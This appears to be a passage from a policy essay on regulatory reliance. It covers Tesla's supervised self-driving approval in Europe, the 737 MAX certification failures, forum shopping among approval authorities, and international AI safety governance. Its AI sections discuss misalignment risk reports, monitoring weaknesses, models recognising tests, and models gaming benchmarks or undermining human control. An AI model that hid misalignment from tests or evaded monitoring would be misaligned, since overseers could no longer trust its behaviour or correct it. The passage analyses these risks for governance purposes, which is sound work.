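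A Swedish official who handled approvals was "quite surprised" to learn about this in April. The Swedish Transport Administration, which is responsible for roads, recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed the function. It wrote in a letter, quoted in World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*, that letting automated systems speed "risks undermining both the legal framework" and the expected safety benefits. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, casts Sweden's vote, and Claims Journal (2026) reported that it was still forming a position in June.

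Germany looked for a compromise. Its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, said in October that he wanted fast EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). His ministry had met Tesla in September to discuss technical details and liability, and they agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. Tesla also offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving because the ministry considered the old name misleading. Bilger said Germany would look at what it could do alone if the EU didn't agree.

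On 3 November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut FSD's speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and other speed functions are off by default, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). RDW found that the changes would not make the car drive worse. It left the approval document unchanged and informed the nine other countries then using it. Two weeks later, it approved further limits, including a requirement to hold the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente (2026), in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

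With the new margin, the car can do 55 km/h in a 50 zone and needs 1.21 times the braking distance it would need at 50. This is a large improvement, and no one needed further testing to see that the old margin was dangerous. But the Swedish Transport Administration objected to automated speeding of any size, and the new margin still allows it. Sweden and the Netherlands could read the same file and still disagree, because the question is what a machine should be allowed to do. Reliance can't settle that question, so the receiving country has to decide it for itself.

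### A confidential safety file

Popa reports that the assessment has been confidential since 2024, at Tesla's request. RDW says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, so it can't always answer questions in detail.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants much more information made public. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) contains nine questions for RDW, including how long drivers take to react with their hands off the wheel, whether the camera detects a phone in the driver's hand, whether RDW tested the system at night or in other countries, and how it assessed overreliance after weeks of use. In June, ETSC said that no public evidence supported RDW's claim that the system contributes positively to road safety.

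ETSC complains that assisted driving hasn't been shown to add anything to the crash-avoidance equipment that EU law already requires. RDW's comparison should be able to test this, since the Teslas without the system also met European safety rules and so presumably had that equipment. RDW hasn't published the result.

ETSC also cites evidence from the United States. NHTSA is investigating whether the American version runs red lights and whether it warns drivers when glare or something else impairs its cameras. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in March that overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. RDW replies that the American and European versions use different software and are not comparable. This is a good answer about red lights if the European software handles them differently, which RDW could demonstrate. It is less convincing about overreliance,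 because people stop paying attention for reasons that have little to do with the software version.

Popa describes American owners who fool the cabin camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. Dutch drivers have to pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on, but this doesn't prevent them from deliberately fooling the camera. A second authority could test in an afternoon whether a doll's head fools the European camera.

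Regulators and the public are in different positions, though the argument about secrecy often treats them alike. Article 39 requires RDW to send other member states the test descriptions and results, so their officials can see at least part of what ETSC cannot. Confidential access is enough for one authority to rely on another, provided it can ask for more than the other chose to send. The public has a different interest, since other road users share the risk without having agreed to it. Medicines regulation offers a model for serving both. The European Medicines Agency publishes an assessment report for each medicine it reviews, after removing commercially confidential material. A similar report on Tesla's system could give the crash comparison, the reaction times and the conditions RDW tested in, without revealing any code.

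The accuracy of Tesla's own figures is also in dispute. In June, a Reuters review found that Tesla had shown Swedish and Dutch regulators safety figures that researchers called misleading (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). Both could be right if the figures played no part in RDW's assessment. Tesla argues that the system saves lives, but experts who examined its methods for Reuters in October said that its study provided no evidence of this. RDW's approval depends only on a finding of equivalent safety, not on Tesla's claim.

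### The vote that may take place on 15 December

The committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting, and the countries still hadn't voted as of 5 December. The Commission moved the committee's next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Jakobi reports that the Commission is preparing a draft decision but wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary to address safety concerns. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November.

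France, which had also been worried about speeding, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026)). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects approval this month, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026). If Germany, France and all twelve countries that allow the system voted for it, it would have 14 votes, one short of the minimum. Accepting the approval doesn't commit a country to voting for it, and in June Estonia was still undecided.

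A yes vote would let Tesla sell its software. ETSC points out that under Article 40 it would also oblige the Commission to start adapting the rules, in this case by proposing changes to UN Regulation 171. An exemption for one company, discussed behind closed doors, could therefore become the rule for every maker. ETSC wants the committee to vote only after public discussions have reached a consensus. This would make the process more open, but it would also give any determined opponent a veto.

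### How the Dutch approval measures up

RDW does best on competence. It ran its own tests, checked how Tesla collected data and had the staff to question Tesla's statistics. It also seems willing to make corrections, since it requires monthly reports and notified the other countries when it tightened the speed margin. Nobody can tell yet how it would respond to a serious crash. ETSC wants crashes to be investigated independently and the findings made public, so that the authority that approved a system isn't the only one judging what went wrong.

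The evidence on RDW's independence is mixed. In November 2025, Tesla urged its supporters to contact RDW about the application, and RDW asked them to stop. RDW said then that it aimed to decide in February 2026, but it didn't decide until April, so it doesn't appear to have given in to the pressure. However, Article 39 also requires the authority that grants approval to apply for EU-wide permission for the product. This gives RDW a stake in showing that its decision was right, and other authorities should consider that when weighing its later assurances.

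The law requires equivalent safety, but outsiders can't see how RDW measured it. The countries that accepted RDW's approval had reasonable grounds if they read the file and asked about local conditions. If they relied only on the certificate and the driver's legal responsibility, they were trusting RDW's reputation.

### What other authorities accepted about the 737 MAX

In aviation, regulators relied heavily on one another's reputations until two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The American FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, validated that certificate the same month after the usual shortened review. Other countries did much the same.

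The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. EASA didn't examine MCAS closely because Boeing and the FAA had not presented it as critical to safety. Brazil's regulator was an exception in that it listed MCAS among the differences pilots had to learn about, even though the FAA had agreed to leave it out of the training requirements.

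On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a correction the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the estimate became public only a year later. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

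China grounded the aircraft the next day, EASA the day after that, and the FAA on 13 March. Once the other authorities used their power to suspend flights, it worked within days, but they had waited for the FAA for over four months after the first crash.

### What the 2019 reviews found

The National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed crews would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted movement by MCAS. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced that movement but left out the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off, so the test pilots had a much easier problem than crews would face in flight.

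A month later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review published its report. The FAA and NASA had carried out the review with nine other aviation authorities, including those of Europe, China, Brazil and Indonesia. The reviewers found that Boeing had described MCAS in fragments across several documents, and that nobody had evaluated it as a complete function. The FAA didn't know enough about it to assess Boeing's work independently. It had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, and the reviewers found signs of undue pressure on some of them. The FAA office overseeing this arrangement had about 45 people, compared with roughly 1,500 at Boeing.

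Under the five conditions, reliance on the FAA was poorly justified in 2017, even though its engineers were among the best in the world. The FAA depended too much on the manufacturer to be independent, its evidence was fragmented, and after the first crash it didn't tell other authorities how serious the risk was. A general peer review might have noticed the small oversight office, but probably not MCAS. The reviewers understood MCAS by following one function through all the documents. Any receiving authority could have done the same in 2017 if it had known which function to pick. The right to choose what to examine is therefore important, because if the manufacturer decides which features are novel or critical, a receiving authority will look where the manufacturer expects problems.

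### How reliance changed

EASA told the FAA that it would not delegate approval of the changes to the MAX. It reviewed the flight controls more broadly than Boeing had proposed and flew its own tests in September 2020. EASA and the Canadian regulator also differed from the FAA on a few points. For example, both let pilots silence a persistent false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. In China, the MAX did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

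The agreement between Europe and the United States remained in force, but EASA said it would examine American designs more closely. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that strengthened the FAA's control over the Boeing employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The authorities still rely on one another, but with more checks on particular features. The extra reviews take time, and it is hard to tell how much they improve safety because nobody can count the crashes they prevent.

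### Granting and receiving authorities under UN Regulation 185

The aviation agreement allowed EASA to make its own decision on the MAX. A receiving authority will have much less freedom under UN Regulation 185, the new rule for automated driving, because the regulation comes under the 1958 agreement on mutual recognition.

The granting authority has most of the duties. It must be competent to assess the company and its vehicle, and it must deal with any fault that another country reports. It must also consult the other authorities before deciding on an application that needs a significant interpretation of the rules.

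The receiving authority can't ask for more tests, but it can check vehicles on sale and report those that don't comply. It can also dispute the first authority's interpretation of the text through the UN forum, but it has to persuade other governments that the interpretation is wrong.

The competence requirements don't apply to receiving authorities, as Britain's representative confirmed when Switzerland asked in January. A good argument for this is that many countries join the agreement because they can't afford to assess every vehicle. If every member had to employ people who could audit a safety case, the smaller ones might have to leave.

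But the agreement also depends on receiving authorities to notice mistakes. An authority can use a light meter to find that a headlamp is too dim, but to find that a safety case overlooks trams in fog, it needs someone who can assess safety cases. Without such a person, it can't use its right to object. Small countries could share a team of assessors, which could choose a few approvals each year to review in detail.

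If the Dutch had been able to approve Tesla's system under a regulation of this kind, Sweden would have had to admit the system from the start, provided Sweden applied the regulation and the system complied. Regulation 185 requires automated vehicles to obey traffic law, so a system with a 50% speed margin should fail. A doubt about icy roads would be harder to establish as non-compliance, so countries have more reason to raise such doubts before the granting authority decides.

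### Do makers choose the most lenient authority?

If an approval from any authority is valid everywhere, a maker has an incentive to apply to the one most likely to say yes. Lawyers call this forum shopping. It can lower standards even if every authority is honest and careful. Suppose each of 27 authorities has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular unsafe system. The chance that at least one of them would approve it is

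1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

A maker that could find that authority would succeed three times out of four. The true figure would be lower, because real authorities' errors are not independent and makers can't know in advance which authority will make one. EU law allows only one application for each type, in one country, so a maker can't try one authority after another, but it can still choose the authority most likely to approve.

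Some of the evidence comes from medical devices. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same dangerous features as ones that makers had already withdrawn. They offered it to private bodies that certify devices in Europe, and some were willing to help it reach the market. The investigation showed that a maker could find a weak certifier, but it can't show how many there were, because the journalists set out to find them.

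For cars, the evidence is more ambiguous. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, for complete vehicles and for parts, in a country that builds few cars. Many of its customers could presumably have gone elsewhere, but they may have chosen RDW for its speed, test track or English-speaking staff rather than for leniency. Tesla also has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and the 18 months of testing make it unlikely that the company chose RDW for leniency. However, RDW did approve a speed margin that several other authorities would have refused.

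The diesel scandal suggests that a maker's home authority can be just as lenient. In 2016 German officials suspected that some Fiat diesels reduced their emissions controls after 22 minutes, shortly after the end of a standard test. Italy, Fiat's home country, had approved the cars, and its transport ministry defended them. Aviation avoids forum shopping by having the country responsible for a design certify it first. Boeing therefore had to go to the FAA, but that didn't prevent the failures over MCAS. Removing the choice of authority helps keep makers from seeking out a lenient one, but it makes a maker's importance to its home country matter more.

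After the diesel scandal, the EU still let carmakers choose which country's authority approves their cars, but it increased supervision. Under the type-approval law that has applied since 2020, the Commission audits national authorities' procedures, can test cars itself and can fine a carmaker up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. Countries must also test a minimum number of cars already on sale. A lenient approval is therefore less valuable, because someone else may test the car later. Later testing works better for exhaust gases than for driving software, because a laboratory can measure exhaust gases in a day.

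The European Medicines Agency's remedy would suit software better. A company can't choose who leads the assessment of its medicine, because a committee of national experts appoints two lead assessors from different countries. A similar arrangement for Regulation 185 could let the maker apply wherever it liked, while the other authorities named a second country, which would examine the parts of the safety case it considered most doubtful. This would cost more and take longer, so it might be worth reserving for new kinds of system. The second country would see the first one's work directly and could tell the others whether to trust it.

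## Shared principles for general-purpose AI

Two authorities can divide the work of checking a robotaxi because both know what it is for and where it will drive. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed use or environment. The same model may plan a ship's voyage, write software for a bank and answer a teenager's questions about medicine, and its developer may not have known about any of these uses when training ended. Governments have still agreed on several sets of safety principles for such models, but defining what would count as meeting them is harder.

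### Starting from a use or from an ability

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call traditional safety engineering "downstream" and the work of model developers "upstream".

Downstream safety engineering starts with a specific use of a system. Engineers identify the hazards of that use, trace each one back to the faults that could cause it, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. The same humanoid robot therefore needs one safety case for a care home and another for a factory. In the care home, it might press too hard against a frail resident, so its engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

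Upstream safety begins with assessing what a model can do. Developers run benchmarks, hire experts to attack the model (red teaming), and look for abilities that could cause great harm anywhere, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model needs stronger safeguards. McDermid and colleagues note that these abilities are not hazards in the engineering sense, because a model that can acquire computing power and run copies of itself might use those abilities to search for signs of cancer or to do great harm.

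Engineers of dangerous machinery may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million hours. When McDermid and colleagues wrote, attackers got past models' safeguards in tens of percent of attempts in some published tests. The researchers point out that nobody can say whether that rate is acceptable without knowing what the model is used for.

### What a safety case can borrow

If a shipping company builds a voyage planner on a general-purpose model, much of an ordinary safety case still applies. Engineers can go through the plan and ask what would happen if something were missing, added, excessive or wrong. For example, the planner might leave out a navigational warning or invent a channel. A separate program can check the route against official charts, and the IMO's code for autonomous ships already requires the master to approve the route.

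Upstream tests that showed when and how often the model invents facts would help the engineers. McDermid and colleagues would like developers to catalogue the general ways models go wrong, so that engineers could interpret them for a ship or a hospital. They say this still needs research.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why other parts of the method don't carry over.

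- Developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, so they can't specify its behaviour in advance or be sure that a list of hazards is complete.
- Evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare with. They argue instead that the model is no worse than whatever people used before, which nobody may ever have certified.
- The company that builds a product often doesn't control the model underneath. If the developer replaces the model, the evidence in the planner's safety case describes something that no longer exists, although the shipping company has changed nothing.

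A customer can sometimes pay to stay on an older version, which solves the last problem until the developer withdraws it.

A developer also needs an argument about the model itself, before anyone has built a product on it. McDermid and colleagues review four that other researchers have proposed:

- **Inability:** the model can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but existing safeguards would prevent it.
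- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges it safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a case of this kind about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The format would be familiar to a nuclear or railway inspector. One of the report's eight main claims is an argument from inability, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims address how unlikely severe hidden misalignment is and how much safeguards would limit the harm. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

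McDermid and colleagues consider deference highly questionable because the adviser may share the model's flaws. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two parts fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a model receives a million dangerous requests a year and two filters each miss 1% of them. If the filters fail independently, the number that gets past both is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100

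If both filters run on the same underlying model and miss the same requests, 10,000 get through. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own model, so although it may well have found mistakes, a regulator shouldn't count it as an independent reviewer.

The statistical methods used on driving records are also less useful for general-purpose AI, because attackers try thousands of wordings and share the one that works, while pedestrians don't look for clothing that a car's detector will miss. A million harmless conversations are therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker can get a model to do.

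### Testing one model in several countries

In one respect, regulators should be able to share evidence about a model across borders more easily than evidence about a car. A car's safety depends partly on local conditions, such as rain and cyclists. A model has the same weights in London and Tokyo, so if it really can't help anyone design a nerve agent in one city, it can't in the other.

National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have begun to examine how far this holds. Their international network, launched in November 2024, started with a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The pilot tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, whether it stuck to a text it was given, and performance in several languages.

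Singapore then led a larger exercise, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Both people and another AI model graded the answers.

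The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI marker both varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute that tested only in English could therefore approve a safeguard that works less well in Telugu. This suggests that a regulator could reuse a foreign institute's findings about what a model can do, but should check the safeguards in the languages its own public speaks.

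A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are models that act through software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Because the methods were so new, the organisers focused on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores. None of the three exercises led to an approval that another country had to accept. The testers mainly learn where their methods differ. China isn't a member of the network, so the exercises can't show whether its testers would agree with the members.

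### What governments have agreed and what they enforce

| Instrument | What it requires | Whom it binds | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Safe and secure systems throughout their life, among other aims | Nobody, though more than 40 governments have endorsed them | None |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | Cooperation on AI safety and compatible rules | Nobody, though ten countries and the EU signed | None |
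| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Developers that offer models in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Detailed ways of meeting those duties | Companies that sign it | Through the Act, since signatories use the code to show that they comply |
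| White House Accord (2026) | Internal controls, monitoring, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies, which signed voluntarily | None in law |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Security assessment, registration of algorithms and lawful content | Services offered to the public in China | Regulators can order a service to stop |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (2026) | Labelling and, for the most powerful models, risk management | Companies that serve Korean users | Fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |

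Under the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that misbehaves. A system that nobody could shut down would fail this principle, but whether a risk is "unreasonable" is at least as hard to measure for a chatbot as for a car.

*AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024), a study for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert, examined how governments had put that principle into their own rules. It mapped which requirements each government imposed, then compared five of them in detail: system safety, data security, registration and licensing, prohibitions, and testing. It found a "patchwork", with differences even among governments that had imposed the same requirement.

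A shared principle is meant to let countries carry it out differently, so a patchwork isn't necessarily a failure. It is a failure when the same system passes in one country and fails in another for no good reason, but comparing texts can't show how often that happens. Giardini and colleagues also had to compare documents of very different legal force. The Chinese documents were regulations, while the American ones were a voluntary framework, a blueprint and an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

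The Seoul Declaration has a narrower membership than the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. China, the European Union and the United States all joined the earlier declaration, but *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026) does not list China among the Seoul signatories. After the Bletchley and Seoul summits, 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, and this agreement may have affected companies' behaviour more than either declaration did.

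The duties for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The postponement that the Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems and did not change these dates.

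The EU's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's strictest rules but fall below the Korean threshold, though both jurisdictions aim to regulate the most powerful models. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company writes its own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable, much as carmakers do under the EU's rules for automated vehicles.

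China comes closest to a pass-or-fail test. Under a technical standard that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. An inspector can easily apply these limits. However, the list of unacceptable content starts with violations of "core socialist values", so a British regulator might borrow the method but would have no use for the results. Zhao's warning about *anquan*, the word for both safety and security, applies more strongly here than to cars, because in this standard the term also covers political content.

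The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 relies on AI companies to regulate themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms more bluntly as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

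None of these instruments requires one country to accept another's assessment of a model. McDermid and colleagues suggest first dividing the work within each country. Sector regulators, such as those for shipping or medicine, would handle products in their fields, including those built on general-purpose models. A national AI regulator would advise them and handle direct uses of the models, as well as failures that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every kind of transport failing at once. Europe already has something like this division, because the AI Act leaves cars, aircraft and ships largely to their own safety laws.

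### A conclusion METR accepts and a process it doubts

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

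It is possible to believe a conclusion and have little faith in the process that produced it. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a reviewer is already 95% sure that the risk is low, because the models can't do much. Suppose also that the developer's methods would report "low risk" 99% of the time when the risk is low, and 90% of the time when it is high. The report then multiplies the odds by

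0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

and the reviewer's confidence rises from 95% to 95.4%. The reviewer agrees with the report but has learned almost nothing from it.

A foreign regulator can rely on the finding for longer if it rests on a sound process, because that confidence would extend to the next model assessed in the same way. Confidence based on a model's limited abilities lasts only until a more capable model arrives, which in this industry takes months. METR's review therefore gives other governments some reason to accept Anthropic's conclusion about its July models, but hardly any reason to accept its conclusion about the next ones.

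The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted their text or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. But some examples Anthropic had left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a government with only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

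METR's findings were similarly divided on another danger, that AI might speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage. In its review of the February 2026 report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

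METR had far more access for that work, but readers of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't see most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other EU governments had a right to the test results when the Dutch authority approved Tesla's system, but a government deciding whether to rely on METR has no comparable right.

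### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the agreement. The guardrails differ a good deal in whether any real system or developer could fail them.

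- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. At present it is hard to see who could show that they pass. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter to Burnham from the government's AI Security Institute, which told him that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. A company that hid an incident for months would plainly fail.
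- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. A developer that let nobody in would fail, and one that kept a veto over what the experts published probably should.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors. Almost any company would say it complies.

The proposal is still an outline. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That offer may be the most practical part of the proposal, since few governments can test an advanced model themselves. Unlike the Seoul Declaration and the institutes' network, the G20 includes China.

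### Whether to agree on principles now

One argument for acting now is that a developer can offer one model to most of the world on the same day, so a weakness in it reaches many countries at once. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference with a Cambridge researcher as co-leader, argues that no country can contain such risks alone. It reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase must reflect growing press attention to AI.

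Delay also makes harmonisation harder, because Europe and South Korea have already written different thresholds into law, and these will become harder to change over time. Chin and colleagues, in a UN University study funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommend a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. Under one of the mechanisms they propose, developers would disclose how a system was designed and how it operates, so that institutions in each country can judge it by their own principles. This is close to reliance, and it doesn't require the countries to agree on what "fair" or "private" means.

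Rivalry is an obvious objection. The World Internet Conference blames export controls and a zero-sum mentality for reducing the scope for cooperation, and American officials could reply that a rival that learns exactly how a model fails may also learn how to build or attack one. Rivals have still reached narrow safety agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent collisions between their warships, and neither had to reveal how its ships worked. Independent checks on AI models are more intrusive than those rules, as Anthropic's redactions show, so secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to the third British guardrail than to the second.

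The most serious objection is that measurement is immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. If governments set a common threshold now, they might choose the wrong one, and the 1958 vehicle agreement shows how hard it can be to tighten a rule that many countries share. Cotra proposes that companies publish more of their evidence so that outsiders can work out what the standards should be.

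Her objection is convincing against any principle that depends on how much risk a model poses, but much weaker against a duty to report incidents or give outside experts access. Governments can impose those duties without knowing the risk, and the resulting information would help them learn to measure it. Aviation authorities investigated crashes long before anyone could calculate the chance of one.

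But even a duty to report incidents needs a shared definition of an incident. McDermid and colleagues suggest that where the possible harm is catastrophic, developers should count an incident each time a safeguard has to act, because waiting until harm occurs would be too late. A government using this definition might record thousands of incidents from a model in a year, while one that counted only actual harm might record none.
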